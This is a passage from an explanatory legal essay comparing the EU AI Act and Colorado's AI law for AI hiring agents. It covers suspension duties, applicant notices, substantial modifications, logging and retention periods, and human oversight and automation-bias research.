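Job applicants are not yet part of the workforce, so they rely on a separate duty to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system. That duty has no express deadline. Telling applicants on the application form would be safest, since a notice that arrives with the rejection is of little use to someone who needed an adjustment for a disability.

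### When a deployer must stop using a system

Even after a system passes every pre-launch check, Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor it. The deployer must suspend its use if it has reason to consider that the system may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when used as instructed. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.

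Suppose recruiters in Lyon notice that the agent cannot find safety certificates for people whose surnames contain letters such as the Polish "ł", and gives them low scores as a result. The employer does not need proof of unlawful discrimination to suspend the agent. It has reason to think the fault may disadvantage people by ethnic origin, and it can continue hiring by reading the applications itself.

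If the employer concludes that discrimination has occurred, it may have a "serious incident" to report, because the definition includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If so, it must inform the provider immediately, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. Article 26(5) does not specify when use may resume or expressly require the employer to reconsider applicants it has already rejected.

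Colorado's act has no equivalent duty to suspend. An employer in Denver that found the same fault could keep using the agent without breaching the act, although it would risk liability under anti-discrimination law.

### Colorado's notice before use

Colorado's notice must state that the deployer used or will use covered ADMT in a decision affecting the consumer, and explain how to get the further information the act provides for. The notice must be reasonably accessible to people with disabilities and people with limited English.

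As worded, the duty applies to each decision, but a deployer can meet it with a standing public notice that is reasonably accessible where consumers deal with the company. One notice can cover thousands of applicants. The act has no waiting period and gives applicants no right to opt out, so someone who objects to the agent can only decline to apply.

A posted notice works less well for people who never see the application form. An agent might search a professional network and score people who have not applied, or rank employees for a promotion they do not know about. A link on the careers page is probably not reasonably accessible to either group at the right time. The employer could notify its staff directly, but it would have to contact the people on the network before the agent's score influenced any decision about them.

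Colorado allows lenders to use the notices that federal credit law already requires, as long as those notices also satisfy the Colorado act. A federal notice explaining why a bank refused a loan arrives after the decision, so the bank probably still needs to post a notice beforehand.

### What Colorado dropped from its 2024 act

Colorado's 2024 act, Senate Bill 24-205, would have required much more preparation. Developers and deployers of high-risk systems would have had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have needed a risk-management policy and programme, and would have had to complete an impact assessment for each system and repeat it every year and within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification. Some deployers with fewer than 50 employees would have been exempt from the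 programme and the assessments.

An impact assessment had to cover the system's purpose, its data, the risk of discrimination, performance measures and the deployer's monitoring plans. A company that complied with the act was presumed to have used reasonable care. The 2026 act has neither the duty of care nor this presumption, and it expressly provides that compliance is no defence under other laws.

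When Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act, he warned legislators in a letter of a complex compliance regime that could hold back innovation, and of a patchwork of state laws. He also objected that the act addressed discriminatory results regardless of intent. These concerns had some force for a small employer, which might have had to assess a product whose training data and design it could not inspect. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate sponsor of the 2024 act, also sponsored its replacement.

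The main argument for keeping the assessments is that individual notices cannot reveal a pattern. If an agent shortlists 40 of 100 men and 24 of 100 equally qualified women, the employer can find the difference in its own records, but each rejected woman sees only her own result. A notice that the employer used AI gives her little reason to suspect discrimination. An assessment would make the employer look for the difference, possibly before the agent rejects anyone.

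Existing anti-discrimination law still gives employers a reason to run such tests, but it also gives cautious employers a reason not to, because the results could be used as evidence against them. The 2024 act removed that choice by requiring assessments. These might often have been superficial, since companies would have assessed their own systems, but the new act has no equivalent requirement.

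### Approval of individual decisions

Neither the EU Act nor Colorado's law generally requires a person to approve each AI-assisted decision before it takes effect. The EU Act requires providers to make human oversight possible and deployers to assign people to it. Colorado provides for human review only if the consumer requests it after an adverse outcome. Texas restricts automated denials of medical treatment in a separate insurance law.

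An employer in Lyon could therefore let the agent send rejections by itself without necessarily breaching the AI Act, if people could monitor the agent and intervene effectively. But this might still breach the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions, which is often the stronger reason for an EU employer to involve a person before a rejection goes out.

The EU Act's clearest exception is for remote biometric identification, which identifies people without their active involvement, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. For example, if a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, two such people must check the match before staff turn the visitor away. The rule does not cover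 a phone or passport gate that only confirms that people are who they claim to be.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. Police and border agencies have some of the strongest reasons to use this technology, so this exception could remove much of the rule's practical effect.

When police search recorded footage for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must also request authorisation, either beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judicial authority or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and reviewable by a court. They do not need authorisation for an initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts. They cannot take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the match.

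### When a change requires a new assessment

AI agents often change after launch, as vendors replace the underlying model and customers connect new tools. In the EU, a high-risk system must go through a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if only its current deployer will use it. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

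A deployer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must supply documentation, explain known limitations and give technical access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that turns a general-purpose assistant into a hiring agent against the vendor's terms could therefore have to complete a full conformity assessment without the vendor's help.

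In Colorado, a developer must notify deployers of a "material update" within a reasonable time. An update is material if the developer knows, or should know, that it is likely to materially affect the system's relevant outputs or performance, or its stated intended use. It can involve the software, model parameters, default settings or documentation. Routine maintenance and bug fixes without such effects do not count. Nobody has to reassess the system, and the notice may arrive after the new version has begun scoring people.

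The table applies both tests to the warehouse agent.

| Change | EU: substantial modification? | Colorado: material update? |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor corrects a display fault | No | No |
| The vendor replaces the model and scores shift noticeably | Yes, if unplanned and compliance is affected | Yes |
| The vendor adds a tool that searches applicants' social media | Probably, unless planned | Yes |
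| The employer connects its own social media search | Probably, and the employer becomes the provider | Probably not, because the developer released nothing |
| The employer lets the agent send rejections unaided | Probably, if the assessment assumed that a recruiter would decide | Probably not |
| The employer starts using the agent for promotions | Yes, if the assessed purpose was external hiring only | No, but employees need notice |

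A new tool can matter even when the agent's task stays the same. Social media searches bring in unreliable data and may reveal an applicant's religion or health, so the provider's earlier tests of accuracy and bias no longer apply to the agent. Permission to send emails removes the recruiter from the process, even though it adds no data, and the Act requires oversight measures to match a system's level of autonomy.

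Schnurr (2026) describes a similar case in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*. A retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it for internal promotions, adds performance and attendance data, and has it analyse video recordings. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate them. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, and companies including Apple and Microsoft supported the project.

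The smaller changes in Schnurr's example are harder to classify. The retailer might extend the tool to all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist through the vendor's settings. Any of these could change who gets an interview. Lowering the cut-off is the easiest to defend if the vendor tested the full range of settings it offers. If the tool was assessed for hiring shop assistants, using it to choose managers looks more like a new purpose, even though the software is the same.

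Whether a later change requires a new assessment therefore depends largely on how broadly the provider framed the original one. A provider might try to avoid later assessments by listing every change it can imagine, but the technical documentation must describe planned changes in detail and show how the system will remain compliant, so a line reserving the right to "add further tools" should not be enough. However, the provider of a self-assessed hiring agent also decides whether a change is substantial, while a notified body decides this for a biometric system it has certified.

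Changes elsewhere can also affect an agent that nobody has modified. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital system that predicts surgical risk passes its scores to a second system, which sets the alarm thresholds for patients on the ward. A planned update improves the first system but shifts its scores, so the second may perform worse because its developers validated it on the old scores. An agent that depends on an outside register or another company's model has the same weakness, so its provider needs to test the whole chain after an update to any part.

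The EU test also affects older systems. A private employer's hiring agent already on the market before December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. The Act's recitals treat such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. This rule could give vendors a reason to delay improvements, including ones that would make an old agent fairer.

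Neither test works well when an agent takes on a new use that nobody planned. A company might give all its staff a general-purpose assistant that can plan tasks and use internal systems, and the assistant might start ranking candidates while helping a manager fill a vacancy. Schnurr argues that the EU rule on changing a system's purpose is not well suited to this case, because the new use comes from the system's own behaviour rather than the company's deliberate choice. Colorado's duties depend on how the output is used, so they apply as soon as the ranking materially influences the manager's decision. But the company had to give notice before that point, when it may not have known the assistant was ranking anyone.

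## What must be logged, by whom and for how long

People often use "logging" for three kinds of record: automatic event logs, decision records and compliance documents. Compliance documents, such as test reports, instructions and copies of public notices, describe the system or the company's procedures and might not mention any applicant.

The EU Act requires event logs and compliance documents but has no general requirement for decision records. Colorado's act requires records that demonstrate compliance but leaves each company to work out which ones it needs. The Texas act does not expressly require private deployers to keep event logs, compliance documents or decision records.

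### Event logs under Article 12

Article 12 of the EU Act, as the European Commission publishes it, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. A form that recruiters fill in by hand to record what the agent did would not meet this requirement, nor would logging that a provider offers only during a trial period.

For most systems, the Act does not list the events. It requires the system to record those relevant to three purposes:

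- Identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification.
- Post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects data on how the system performs after sale.
- Monitoring by the deployer while it uses the system.

For the warehouse agent, the relevant events would probably include failed searches of the certificate register, a switch to a new model and each score. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, explains that a log of each inference (one run of the model, from input to output) can serve all three purposes. Such a log helps engineers find the inputs that caused a fault and detect drift, a gradual change in the data or in the system's performance.

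These purposes concern how the system works, so a rejected applicant may find little in the logs about why they were rejected. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard on logging, defines traceability under Article 12 in the same way. The logs must let an authority or the provider verify that the system ran like the version on the market and within its intended purpose. A log might meet this requirement by showing that version 4.2 scored 87 warehouse applications without an error, even if it didn't show why one of them scored 38.

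Article 12 also governs only what the system can record and does not require the employer to leave logging switched on. Article 26 largely fills this gap by requiring deployers to follow the provider's instructions, which must explain, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

### The list for remote biometric identification

The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must include at least:

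- The date and time at which each use started and ended.
- The reference database against which the system checked its input.
- The input data that led to a match.
- The identity of the people who verified the result.

For the stadium with a list of banned fans, the log would show when the cameras were running, which list they used, the image that produced a match and the two employees who confirmed it. The minimum logging requirements do not cover images that produced no match. This protects most visitors' privacy, but the logs may not show how often the system missed a banned fan. Police who search recorded footage must also document each use in the relevant police file.

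Article 12(3) limits this list to remote biometric identification, but some compliance guides apply it more widely. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company guide still in development, presents a similar list as the minimum for high-risk systems in general. An employer that relied on the guide might record when its hiring agent was running and who oversaw it, but not the failed certificate searches that lowered applicants' scores.

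### How long to keep records in the EU

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the automatic logs that they control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. They must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the documents that EU financial services law already requires.

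Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, the quality management documents and the declaration of conformity for much longer, until ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. An authority investigating the warehouse agent after three years could therefore still read the provider's test results, but the logs of what the agent did with real applicants might be gone.

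Who controls the logs depends on how the employer uses the agent. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor probably controls the detailed logs and the employer controls only the part it can download. If the agent sends each application to another company's general-purpose model, that company may hold the only full copy of what the model received and returned. Articles 19 and 26(6) do not require that company to keep the copy, because it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the hiring agent. The vendor would have to store its own copy or arrange access by contract.

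### Colorado's record-keeping sections

Colorado law requires developers (section 6-1-1702(4)) and deployers (section 6-1-1703) to keep "records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for at least three years, or longer if another state or federal law requires it.

The developer's records "include" version identifiers, changelogs (lists of what changed between versions), and the documentation and notices of material updates it gave to deployers. Under the act, a deployer's records "may include, as applicable" version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of material mitigation changes, which probably means changes made to reduce a known risk. The developer therefore has to keep the items on its list, while the deployer's list gives examples.

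The three years also start at different times, as the table shows.

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU event logs | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | Six months |
| EU technical documentation | Provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| Colorado developer's records | Developer | Three years after creating the record |
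| Colorado deployer's records | Deployer | Three years after the consequential decision |

A developer that writes the changelog for version 4.2 in January 2027 may delete it in January 2030. But if an employer in Denver still uses that version to reject someone in December 2029, the employer may need the changelog until December 2032. The employer should save a copy when the developer releases the version, because the developer may no longer have one when the attorney general asks for it.

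A document that supports many decisions must be kept until the retention period for the latest decision ends. If the employer posts a notice about the agent on its careers page from January 2027 to March 2029, it must keep proof of that notice until March 2032.

### Why Colorado deployers need a record of each decision

Colorado's act mentions logs only in the word "changelogs". But most of a deployer's duties concern a single decision about one person, so without records of that decision, the deployer can rarely prove that it complied.

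When the Denver employer rejects the applicant who scored 38, the retention period and the 30-day deadline for explaining the rejection both run from that decision. The employer therefore needs to know when it decided and when it sent the explanation. The explanation has to describe the agent's role. To show that the description was accurate, the employer needs the score and some evidence of how the recruiter used it.

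The applicant can then ask which version of the agent the employer used. A changelog lists every version, but only a record of the decision can show which one scored the applicant. If the applicant asks for human review, the reviewer must consider any relevant primary evidence available, such as the application and the safety certificates. If the employer has deleted these, the reviewer has little except the score.

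By this point the employer has a decision record, although the act does not explicitly require one. Policies, templates and changelogs would show that the employer had a procedure, but not that it followed the procedure for this applicant.

A copy of each rejection letter proves what the employer told the applicant and when, but not that the explanation was true. A standard letter could describe a careful human assessment that never took place. This is a problem for a small employer who argues that the copies are enough because the act requires only "reasonably necessary" records.

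The Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules made it harder to rely on letters alone. A deployer would breach the act if it could not explain how the tool influenced the decision or used the person's data, or could not accurately give the main reasons for the tool's influence. Applicants could also request their final score and all the inputs about them. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warned that companies may need explanations of individual decisions, and histories of the data behind them, that their vendors do not currently supply.

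Employers can keep fewer records on applicants they hire than on those they reject, because the act does not require them to explain a favourable decision. Lenders have less room to do this, because they need the files of their best-treated customers to judge whether another borrower's terms were materially worse.

A company that relies on a recruiter's independent judgment to stay outside the act also needs records of the recruiter's decisions. Fisher Phillips advised employers to record when decision-makers form their judgments, what independent information they review and what authority they have to override the tool.

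### Whether logs must identify a person or an agent

Neither law generally requires a log to name the person who made or approved a decision, though EU law does for remote biometric identification. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 does not require the log to show which overseer was on duty or whether anyone opened an application.

Colorado's statute does not require the recruiter's name either, but the employer must be able to tell a rejected applicant the tool's name, version and developer.

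The August draft rules would require more records when an applicant obtains a human review. The deployer would have to keep a record of the reviewer's identity, authority, relevant training and access to information about the tool. It would also have to record the times of the review, the evidence available, the result and a written justification.

The draft has no matching rule for the recruiter who made the original decision. But it requires that, where feasible, the reviewer be neither that recruiter nor the recruiter's subordinate. An employer cannot show that it chose an independent reviewer unless it knows who rejected the applicant, so in practice it needs the recruiter's name as well.

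Neither the EU AI Act nor the Colorado statute expressly requires logs to distinguish one AI agent from another. Suppose a hiring system uses separate agents to read the application, check the certificates and write the score. Article 12 of the EU Act treats them as one system if the provider sells them as one. Its purposes may still require separate entries, because a provider that sees scores fall unexpectedly has to find out which agent caused the change. In Colorado, a single version number for the whole product might be enough, even if it contains no information about the individual agents.

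*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for Article 12 when people and AI work together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight, which such logs do not capture. In the warehouse case, a complete technical log would show that the agent wrote 38 and the recruiter sent a rejection, but it might not show that the recruiter had seen only the ranked list.

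The paper's argument that every log must record how people exercised oversight goes beyond the wording of Article 12, which requires logs to identify human reviewers only for biometric systems. The drafters would hardly have needed to add that requirement for one category if they had meant every log to record human oversight. The argument is stronger as advice than as a legal claim, because an employer that records only the agent's actions cannot show that its overseers did anything.

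### What the draft standards would record

Two standards in preparation could settle much of what Article 12 leaves open. One is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging. The other, prEN 18229-1, is a draft from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) that applies the AI Act's logging rules and refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for part of its content.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had entered its enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS, 2026) listed 27 July as the next date in that process. The listing for the CEN draft gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the duties for hiring systems begin. Providers get the presumption of conformity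 only after the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, which could take longer.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the international draft of November 2025, describes five parts a log entry can have: the time, the source of the entry, the type of event, the data itself and an indicator of severity. The source can be a component, a system, a user or an outside observer, so an entry can identify a particular agent or recruiter. The draft's examples of event types include a user override. The draft also mentions handoffs of decisions between AI systems, which matter when several agents work on one application.

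The draft groups the triggers for logging under operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Operational triggers include software errors, unusual inputs and user requests. Monitoring triggers include signs of an attack, unwanted bias and model drift. The organisation largely decides which events to log, based on risk, and must explain its criteria in the technical documentation.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German electrical engineering association, summarises the draft's section on what to log. Most items concern errors, such as error codes, failed operations, repeated attempts and recovery steps. The section also covers timestamps, component identifiers and, "where privacy permits", user IDs. These records would help an engineer fix a crash, but discrimination often involves no software error. An agent can mark down a parent for a gap in employment without triggering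 an error, so a provider would have to choose to log the score and the factors behind it.

The European draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen. For example, if the agent should have searched the certificate register but did not, the missing search can count as an event. The draft also has a section on events that help deployers monitor the system and, for remote biometric identification, a section on the people involved in review.

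The draft also says that if a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the logs must last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Its definition of harm includes interference with fundamental rights, whether or not the person affected knows about it. A discriminatory rejection could therefore count as harm even if the applicant suspects nothing, and it is arguably irreversible once someone else has the job. If this wording remains in the final version, some providers will have to plan to keep logs for well over six months.

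### Whether six months is long enough

Six months may be too short to discover discrimination, because a pattern often appears only when enough people have applied. Suppose the warehouse agent shortlists 40% of men and 24% of equally qualified women, and the company receives 25 applications from each group every six months. The agent would then shortlist, on average, ten men and six women in that time. An agent that treated both groups equally would produce a gap at least that large by chance more than one time in five.

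After two years, the totals are 40 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women. Chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50, so the company would have good reason to investigate. If it deletes everything after six months, it will only ever have the first, inconclusive figures.

The time limits for legal claims also differ widely between EU countries. In Germany, a rejected applicant usually has two months to make a written claim for discrimination compensation and another three months to sue, so keeping logs for six months would cover most cases. French law allows five years from when the discrimination comes to light. A French employer that kept its logs only for the minimum period could therefore face a claim years after deleting them.

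The case for deleting logs early comes from the GDPR. Its principle of data minimisation limits personal data to what is necessary for a purpose, and its principle of storage limitation allows organisations to keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. These principles protect the same applicants who might later need the logs as evidence. A detailed log of a hiring agent could contain a whole CV, an explanation of a long illness and the results of a social media search. Most rejected applicants will never bring a claim, but a breach could expose the data of all of them.

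The two laws conflict less than this suggests. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, and the GDPR sets no fixed maximum. The GDPR lets organisations keep data for longer if they have a legitimate purpose, and it limits the right to erasure where someone needs the data to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. For the first six months, the employer can rely on a specific legal duty to justify keeping the logs. After that, it has to explain why a longer period is necessary, and the possibility that the logs might be useful would not be a good enough reason.

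Data minimisation is a better reason to limit what the company keeps than to keep nothing. To find the gap between men and women, the company needs each applicant's sex, relevant qualifications, score and result, along with the date and the version of the agent, but not the full text of every CV. Removing names lowers the risk, although the data is still personal if the company can link it to individuals. An applicant's own claim requires more detail, which is a reason to keep a compact decision record for longer than the raw logs.

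Keeping logs for longer would not expose every kind of discrimination. Employers often do not know applicants' ethnicity, and the GDPR restricts collecting it, so even ten years of logs might not show that an agent favoured one ethnic group.

The complaint about six months is therefore right about the rule's likely effect, though the law does not require anyone to delete logs at that point. Vendors will probably make six months the default, and an employer that fears what its logs might reveal can cite data protection as a reason to accept it. Accepting it would often be a mistake. Under EU equality law, once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate, which would be difficult without logs.

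Colorado's three-year retention period avoids most of this problem in employment cases, because a rejected applicant generally has 300 days to file a discrimination charge with the state. But it covers only the records needed to demonstrate compliance with the Colorado act, so an employer could keep every letter and version number for three years and still lack the figures that would reveal a pattern of discrimination.

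## Human oversight under the EU Act, and whether people correct AI errors

Article 14 of the EU Act aims to let people catch an AI system's errors while it is running, whereas logs help an organisation find them afterwards. The article requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. This oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

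### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14(4) lists what overseers must be able to do. The provider has to enable each ability "as appropriate and proportionate", so it has to do less for a simple sorting tool than for an agent that acts by itself.

Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and to monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected results. A recruiter using the warehouse agent therefore needs more than a score of 38. The recruiter should know that the agent searches only one certificate register, and should be able to see when a search has failed.

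The people overseeing a system must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. The Act stresses this for systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, as most hiring agents do. This requirement is weak because a recruiter can know about the bias and still rely too much on the output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal article, examines how hard the requirement is to enforce. An authority that confirms the vendor put a warning on the screen still cannot easily check whether the recruiter kept it in mind.

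Interpreting the output correctly is a separate ability. A score of 38 could mean the applicant meets 38% of the listed requirements, has a 38% chance of lasting a year in the job, or ranks above 38% of the other applicants. A recruiter who mistakes the ranking for one of the other two measures could reject a strong applicant who ranked low in a very strong field.

Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system. For example, a recruiter might want to read an application without the agent because the applicant trained abroad. A company rule that the agent must score every application before anyone considers it would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

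Finally, overseers must be able to intervene, or to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. For a factory machine, that usually means stopping the moving parts. But stopping an agent that pays benefits halfway through a payment run could leave some families without money, so the safe state might be to repeat last month's payments until a person has looked at the problem.

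### What the provider builds and what the deployer supplies

Under Article 14(3), the provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The warehouse agent's vendor might build an override button and a display of failed searches, and recommend in the instructions that a second recruiter read a sample of the rejected applications.

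Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them "the necessary support". A recruiter may know warehouse work well but need training on how the agent calculates its scores. A recruiter who needs a manager's consent to interview anyone with a score below 50 lacks authority. The Act does not define support, but support probably includes enough time, access to the original documents and someone to ask when the agent behaves oddly.

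Article 26(3) lets deployers organise their own staff and activities when they carry out the provider's oversight measures, and the Act sets no limit on how many cases one person may oversee. A recruiter who must review 300 applications in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. Even if the vendor had met every requirement of Article 14 and the recruiter had completed the training, the oversight would achieve little. An authority could argue that the employer had failed to provide "support", but its argument would depend on that word, which the Act does not define.

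*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this division of responsibility, concluding that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. The criticism is strongest for workloads, deadlines and incentives, because the employer sets them and the provider may never learn of them.

Authorities will also have trouble testing compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between checklists and experiments. An experiment can measure whether overseers catch errors, but it costs more than a checklist and has to fit the workplace. A checklist can only confirm that an override button exists and that the staff attended a course.

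### Approval, monitoring and stop controls

An agent that needs approval prepares a step and waits for a person to agree. A monitored agent acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A stop control halts the agent altogether. Article 14 requires that people can intervene and stop the system, but it rarely requires them to approve each decision.

Monitoring and stop controls are less effective when an agent acts quickly. Suppose the warehouse agent processes an application every five seconds and emails the rejections itself. After ten minutes, a recruiter notices that it is rejecting everyone whose certificate search failed, and presses the stop button. By then the agent has handled 120 applications. Stopping it protects later applicants, but the recruiter still has to work out which of the first 120 were wrongly rejected.

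Requiring approval would have held every email until the recruiter reviewed it. But at one minute each, the recruiter would have needed two hours to review ten minutes of the agent's work, and would have been tempted to approve the emails without reading them.

A delay often works better than either. If the employer holds all rejections until the next morning, the agent can still work at full speed, and the recruiter can review the whole batch before it goes out. The recruiter might then notice that rejections have doubled since the day before, which is hard to see when approving emails one at a time.

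A person has to intervene before the agent takes a step that nobody can undo, so the right control depends on the step as well as the system.

| The agent's step | Can a person undo it? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a score | Yes, until someone acts on it | Monitoring |
| Sends a rejection | Partly, while the job is still open | Delay and batch review |
| Asks the applicant's current employer for a reference | No | Approval |
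| Offers the job to someone | Not without difficulty | Approval |
| Deletes an application | Only if there is a backup | No permission to delete |

Reversing an output does not help an applicant whose boss has already learned that they are looking for another job. The Act does not expressly require human approval for irreversible steps, but a provider that let its agent take them without approval would struggle to show that its oversight measures matched the agent's autonomy.

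Withholding a permission is the most reliable control because it does not depend on anyone's attention. An agent without email access cannot send a mistaken email. An employer should use approval sparingly because it depends heavily on the approver's attention. A recruiter who has approved 40 harmless register searches in a morning may approve the next request without reading it, even if it is a request to contact the applicant's boss.

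### Early research on human oversight

Oversight corrects an error only if the overseer can recognise it, has the time and information to look for it, and is free to act on it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), Ben Green, who researches algorithms in government, questioned whether people meet these conditions. He surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some protected officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm, and others required "meaningful" human input.

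Green concluded from the available evidence that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies can do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. For example, a benefits agency that puts a caseworker at the end of an automated process can blame the caseworker when the process fails.

Research on automation bias began in aviation and found two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem the system did not flag.

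An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The effect would probably be smaller in a hospital, because few products could be wrong 30% of the time and keep their users' trust.

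*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

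People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

One experiment in the review found both patterns. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is a difficulty for Article 14, because AI has improved greatly since 2023 and overseers will increasingly be less accurate than the AI they oversee.

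However, the meta-analysis measured average performance, while Article 14 is about risks to people's rights. Suppose an agent makes 20 errors in 1,000 applications. An overseer catches ten of them but also wrongly overrides 3% of the 980 correct results, adding about 29 new errors. Oversight has raised the total from 20 errors to about 39, but it may still be worthwhile if the ten were unlawful rejections and the new errors were unnecessary interviews. The experiments also varied so much that their average is a poor guide to any one workplace.

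### The Commission's experiment with hiring and lending professionals

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment on discrimination, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as job and loan applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The researchers then trained AI models to predict how well each applicant had done.

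Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. A group of 460 decided alone, and 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The other 477 had advice from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.

The researchers told the professionals which AI they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Those users still followed it as much as others followed the fair one. Without AI, the professionals had tended to favour women. With the generic AI, their choices disadvantaged both women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

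The experiment had no group that used the generic AI without a warning, so it cannot show that the warning had no effect. But the system's bias still affected the choices of trained professionals who had been told about it, which suggests that a legal duty requiring only awareness may not be enough.

The professionals often rejected the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. A biased system can lead even people who often reject its advice to discriminate, because a small effect in the same direction adds up over many decisions.

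The experiment was artificial in some ways. Adding up numbers for five minutes is not much like a real job, and in follow-up discussions participants questioned the researchers' choice of facts to show them about the applicants. But the participants had relevant jobs, and 55% of them often used decision-support software at work.

### Whether overseers recognise errors

Newer experiments have tested people who review the output of large language models, the technology behind most AI agents. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the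 six suggestions.

Doctors given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and those whose suggestions included planted errors scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The average covers all six cases, so if the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the doctors lost about 28 points on those. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants had consulted ChatGPT.

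The trial was small and had no untrained group, so it does not show that the course was useless. But the doctors missed many of the errors even after 20 hours of training, which is more than most employers are likely to give a recruiter.

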